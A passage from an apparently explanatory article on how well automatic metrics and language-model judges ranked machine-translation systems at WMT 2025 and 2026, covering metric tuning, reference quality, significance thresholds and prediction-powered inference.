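| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.515 | 0.484 |
| Source-only metric | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.193 |

The source-only metric predicts a score from the source text alone, so its result is roughly what a metric can achieve without any information about the systems. CometKiwi did hardly better. *In the Blind* also found weak agreement between learned metrics and people on 37 of that year's systems. Kendall's τ averaged 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET, another learned metric, so they ordered about 64%, 58% and 56% of pairs the same way people did.

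GPT-4.1, a large language model, was prompted to rate each translation without a reference translation or any training for the task. It was also one of the translation systems under evaluation, so it may have favoured its own output. But Claude 4, which was also evaluated as a translation system, scored 0.833 as a judge, so such bias is unlikely to explain much of the result. Both models were much worse at judging single segments, where Claude 4 scored 0.352.

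To calculate SPA quickly, Lavie and colleagues averaged the BLEU scores of individual segments. They acknowledge that this is technically incorrect, since BLEU should add up the matches over the whole test set. It made little difference here, because pairwise accuracy, which uses the proper BLEU score for each system, was 0.767.

### Systems tuned to a metric

Some developers optimised their systems for the metrics they expected WMT to use. A system can generate many translations of a segment and output the one a metric scores highest, or its developers can use the metric's score as a reward in training. Either method may improve translations, but it also exploits the metric's errors.

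Suppose that a metric's score for each candidate translation is its quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, both normally distributed. If the system picks the candidate with the highest score, the share of the gain in score that reflects better quality is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error among the candidates. If both are 1, the best-scoring of 100 candidates will score about 3.5 points above the average candidate, but its quality will be only about 1.8 points higher. The metric therefore overrates this system by 1.8 points compared with a system that did not use the metric. A metric with similar errors will overrate it too, so averaging several learned metrics only partly solves the problem.

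The preliminary ranking contains cases that look like this. For English to Czech, it gave nearly the same overall rank to Claude 4 and to Laniqo, a much smaller system:

| Scored by | Laniqo | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.643 | 0.606 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to zero is better) | −6.5 | −7.9 |
| xCOMET | 0.608 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 69.9 | 83.0 |
| Command A as a judge | 67.3 | 78.6 |

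Laniqo scored higher than Claude 4 on all three learned metrics, while Claude 4 scored more than 10 points higher than Laniqo with both language models as judges. Tuning to learned metrics would produce this pattern, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that it did. Systems can also be tuned to language-model judges. Kocmi and colleagues report that some participants had used one of the ranking's prompts for these judges as a reward.

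Lavie and colleagues tested how much tuning mattered by recalculating SPA for systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services:

| Metric | All systems | Without systems that may have been tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
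| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |

COMET-22 matched BLEU on the remaining systems. BLEU's result hardly changed, so these systems were not simply easier to rank, and tuning is a good explanation for why COMET-22 had trailed BLEU. But tuning doesn't explain why COMET-22 did no better than BLEU, when learned metrics had done much better in earlier comparisons, or why CometKiwi remained so weak.

Developers also used to tune their systems for high BLEU scores. Few do so now, which makes BLEU more useful as a check on systems tuned for something else. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

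### Harder texts, more languages and good references

The 2025 texts differed from those used to train COMET-22. WMT's organisers chose difficult texts and divided them into segments of about 100 words, while the older ratings were mostly of single sentences. Researchers have also tested learned metrics mostly on single sentences. Because the 2025 segments were longer, there were fewer of them, which makes every metric's result less certain.

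The choice of what to evaluate may also have favoured BLEU. People evaluated only the half of the segments that systems had translated most differently, and the organisers measured those differences with chrF, which rewards shared wording much as BLEU does. The organisers also used the preliminary ranking to choose which systems people would evaluate. This will have included some systems that learned metrics overrated and excluded some that they underrated, which would make learned metrics look worse. It can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 also contributed to the preliminary ranking and still came first.

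The languages were more varied too, and some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could find catastrophic translations, meaning those that an annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the *F1 score*, which is high only if a metric finds most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms:

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
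|---|---|---|---|
| A second annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| Source-only metric | 76% | 18% | 8% |

So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that even the source-only metric scored 76%, and neither BLEU nor COMET-22 did much better. BLEU scored higher than COMET-22 for Bhojpuri but much lower for Serbian, so these failures do not explain BLEU's overall lead.

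BLEU appeared to benefit more than COMET-22 from good references. Annotators ranked the reference above every system in five language pairs and around the middle in three. BLEU's SPA was 0.151 lower in the three pairs with weak references than in the five with strong ones, while COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. GPT-4.1 did not use the references, and its SPA was 0.030 lower, which suggests that the two groups were otherwise about equally hard. The comparison is rough because it covers only eight language pairs, but it is consistent with BLEU's reliance on matching words against the reference. BLEU could not be used for the two pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai, where GPT-4.1 reached 0.725.

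### How large a lead has to be

Lavie and colleagues used the 14 language pairs with references to estimate how large a difference between two BLEU or COMET-22 scores must be to be meaningful. They looked for the smallest difference that has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on the metric's own scores, and the smallest that gives 80% confidence that human annotators would also find a significant difference.

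| Metric | Significant on the metric's own scores | Significant to human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

To convince people that one system is better, its lead on any of these metrics must be three to four times as large as the lead needed to pass the metric's own significance test. A result like "BLEU rose by one point, p < 0.05" shows that the score rose, but is much weaker evidence that readers would notice. Learned metrics have the same problem, though their scores are on a different scale. Lavie and colleagues stress that the thresholds don't replace a significance test or a human evaluation.

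### The 2026 results

Learned metrics did not regain their lead in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces part of WMT's results for eight language pairs. Its table omits ordinary BLEU but includes spBLEU, which applies BLEU's formula to pieces of words. In 2025, spBLEU was slightly ahead of BLEU, at 0.784 against 0.770.

| Metric | SPA | Correlation on single segments |
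|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The last column shows how well differences between a metric's scores for translations of the same segment match the differences between people's scores. COMET-22 did better than spBLEU on this measure but worse at ranking systems.

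WMT planned for people to evaluate nearly every system in 2026, so a preliminary ranking is unlikely to explain COMET-22's lower SPA that year. Including weak systems also makes ranking easier, which may be why all these metrics scored higher than in 2025.

The references had also changed. WMT announced that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. The selection method in *In the Blind* uses MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET to choose among several systems' translations. If a reference comes from such a method, spBLEU measures how closely a system's wording matches a translation chosen using learned metrics, so its score is no longer independent of theirs.

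Language models outperformed every older kind of metric in both years, but model size mattered in 2025, when two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored about 0.67, well below BLEU. *CompactQE*, a more recent paper by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked systems better than earlier learned metrics did. A developer can run such a model without sending confidential text to another company.

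Tencent also compared its evaluation method, which uses language models as judges, with ten annotators who had studied English. Each annotator scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the ten annotators' scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of the automatic method. These figures don't compare reliability fairly, because ten runs of one program are more like one person answering ten times. The comparison of accuracy, which used scores revised by translation experts as the reference, is more informative. The automatic method ordered 59.9% of pairs correctly and the annotators averaged 54.7%, though three of the ten did better than the automatic method.

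### Combining metric scores with human ratings

Evaluators can usually afford only a few human ratings. Gao and colleagues combine these with metric scores through *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that uses the metric to make a human evaluation more precise.

Suppose that people rate both systems' translations of some segments, and a metric scores the translations of those segments and of many others. Let $\bar{Y}$ be system A's average lead over system B in the human ratings, $\bar{F}_L$ its average lead according to the metric on the same segments, and $\bar{F}_U$ its lead according to the metric on the segments that nobody rated. The combined estimate of A's lead is

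$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{F}_U - \bar{F}_L)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much the metric counts. For example, people rate 200 segments and give A a lead of 1 point. The metric gives A a lead of 3 points on those segments but 5 points on 1,800 others, which suggests that the 200 were unusually bad for A. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate rises to 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 2 points.

The metric's bias cancels out as long as the rated segments are a random sample. For example, if the metric always scores A 10 points too high, both $\bar{F}_U$ and $\bar{F}_L$ rise by 10 and the estimate stays the same. If evaluators rate only the segments that systems translated most differently, as WMT did in 2025, the bias may differ between the rated and unrated segments, and the estimate for the whole test set could be wrong.

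With the best choice of $\lambda$ and many more unrated segments than rated ones, the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and metric leads on individual segments. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.6 saves 36%. Even a negative correlation can help, because $\lambda$ can be negative.

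Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, using 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones. The confidence intervals were narrower with BLEU than with human ratings alone, and much narrower with MetricX. Intervals calculated only from a language-model judge's scores were very narrow, but they contained the human result only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. When they combined the same judge's scores with human ratings, the figure was close to 95%.

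A metric can therefore rank systems less accurately than BLEU when used alone and still save more human work. Its ranking accuracy depends on whether it is biased toward some systems, and the human ratings correct that bias. The saving depends on how well the metric tracks differences between segments, and COMET-22 did better than spBLEU on a similar measure in 2026.

Comparing two systems also takes fewer human ratings for the same precision if people rate both systems on the same segments. Rating different segments for each system increased the variance of a purely human comparison by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. With small samples, the standard significance test for the combined estimate can produce too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer alternative. The method removes only the metric's bias, so if the raters undervalue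 free translations, the combined estimate will share that bias.
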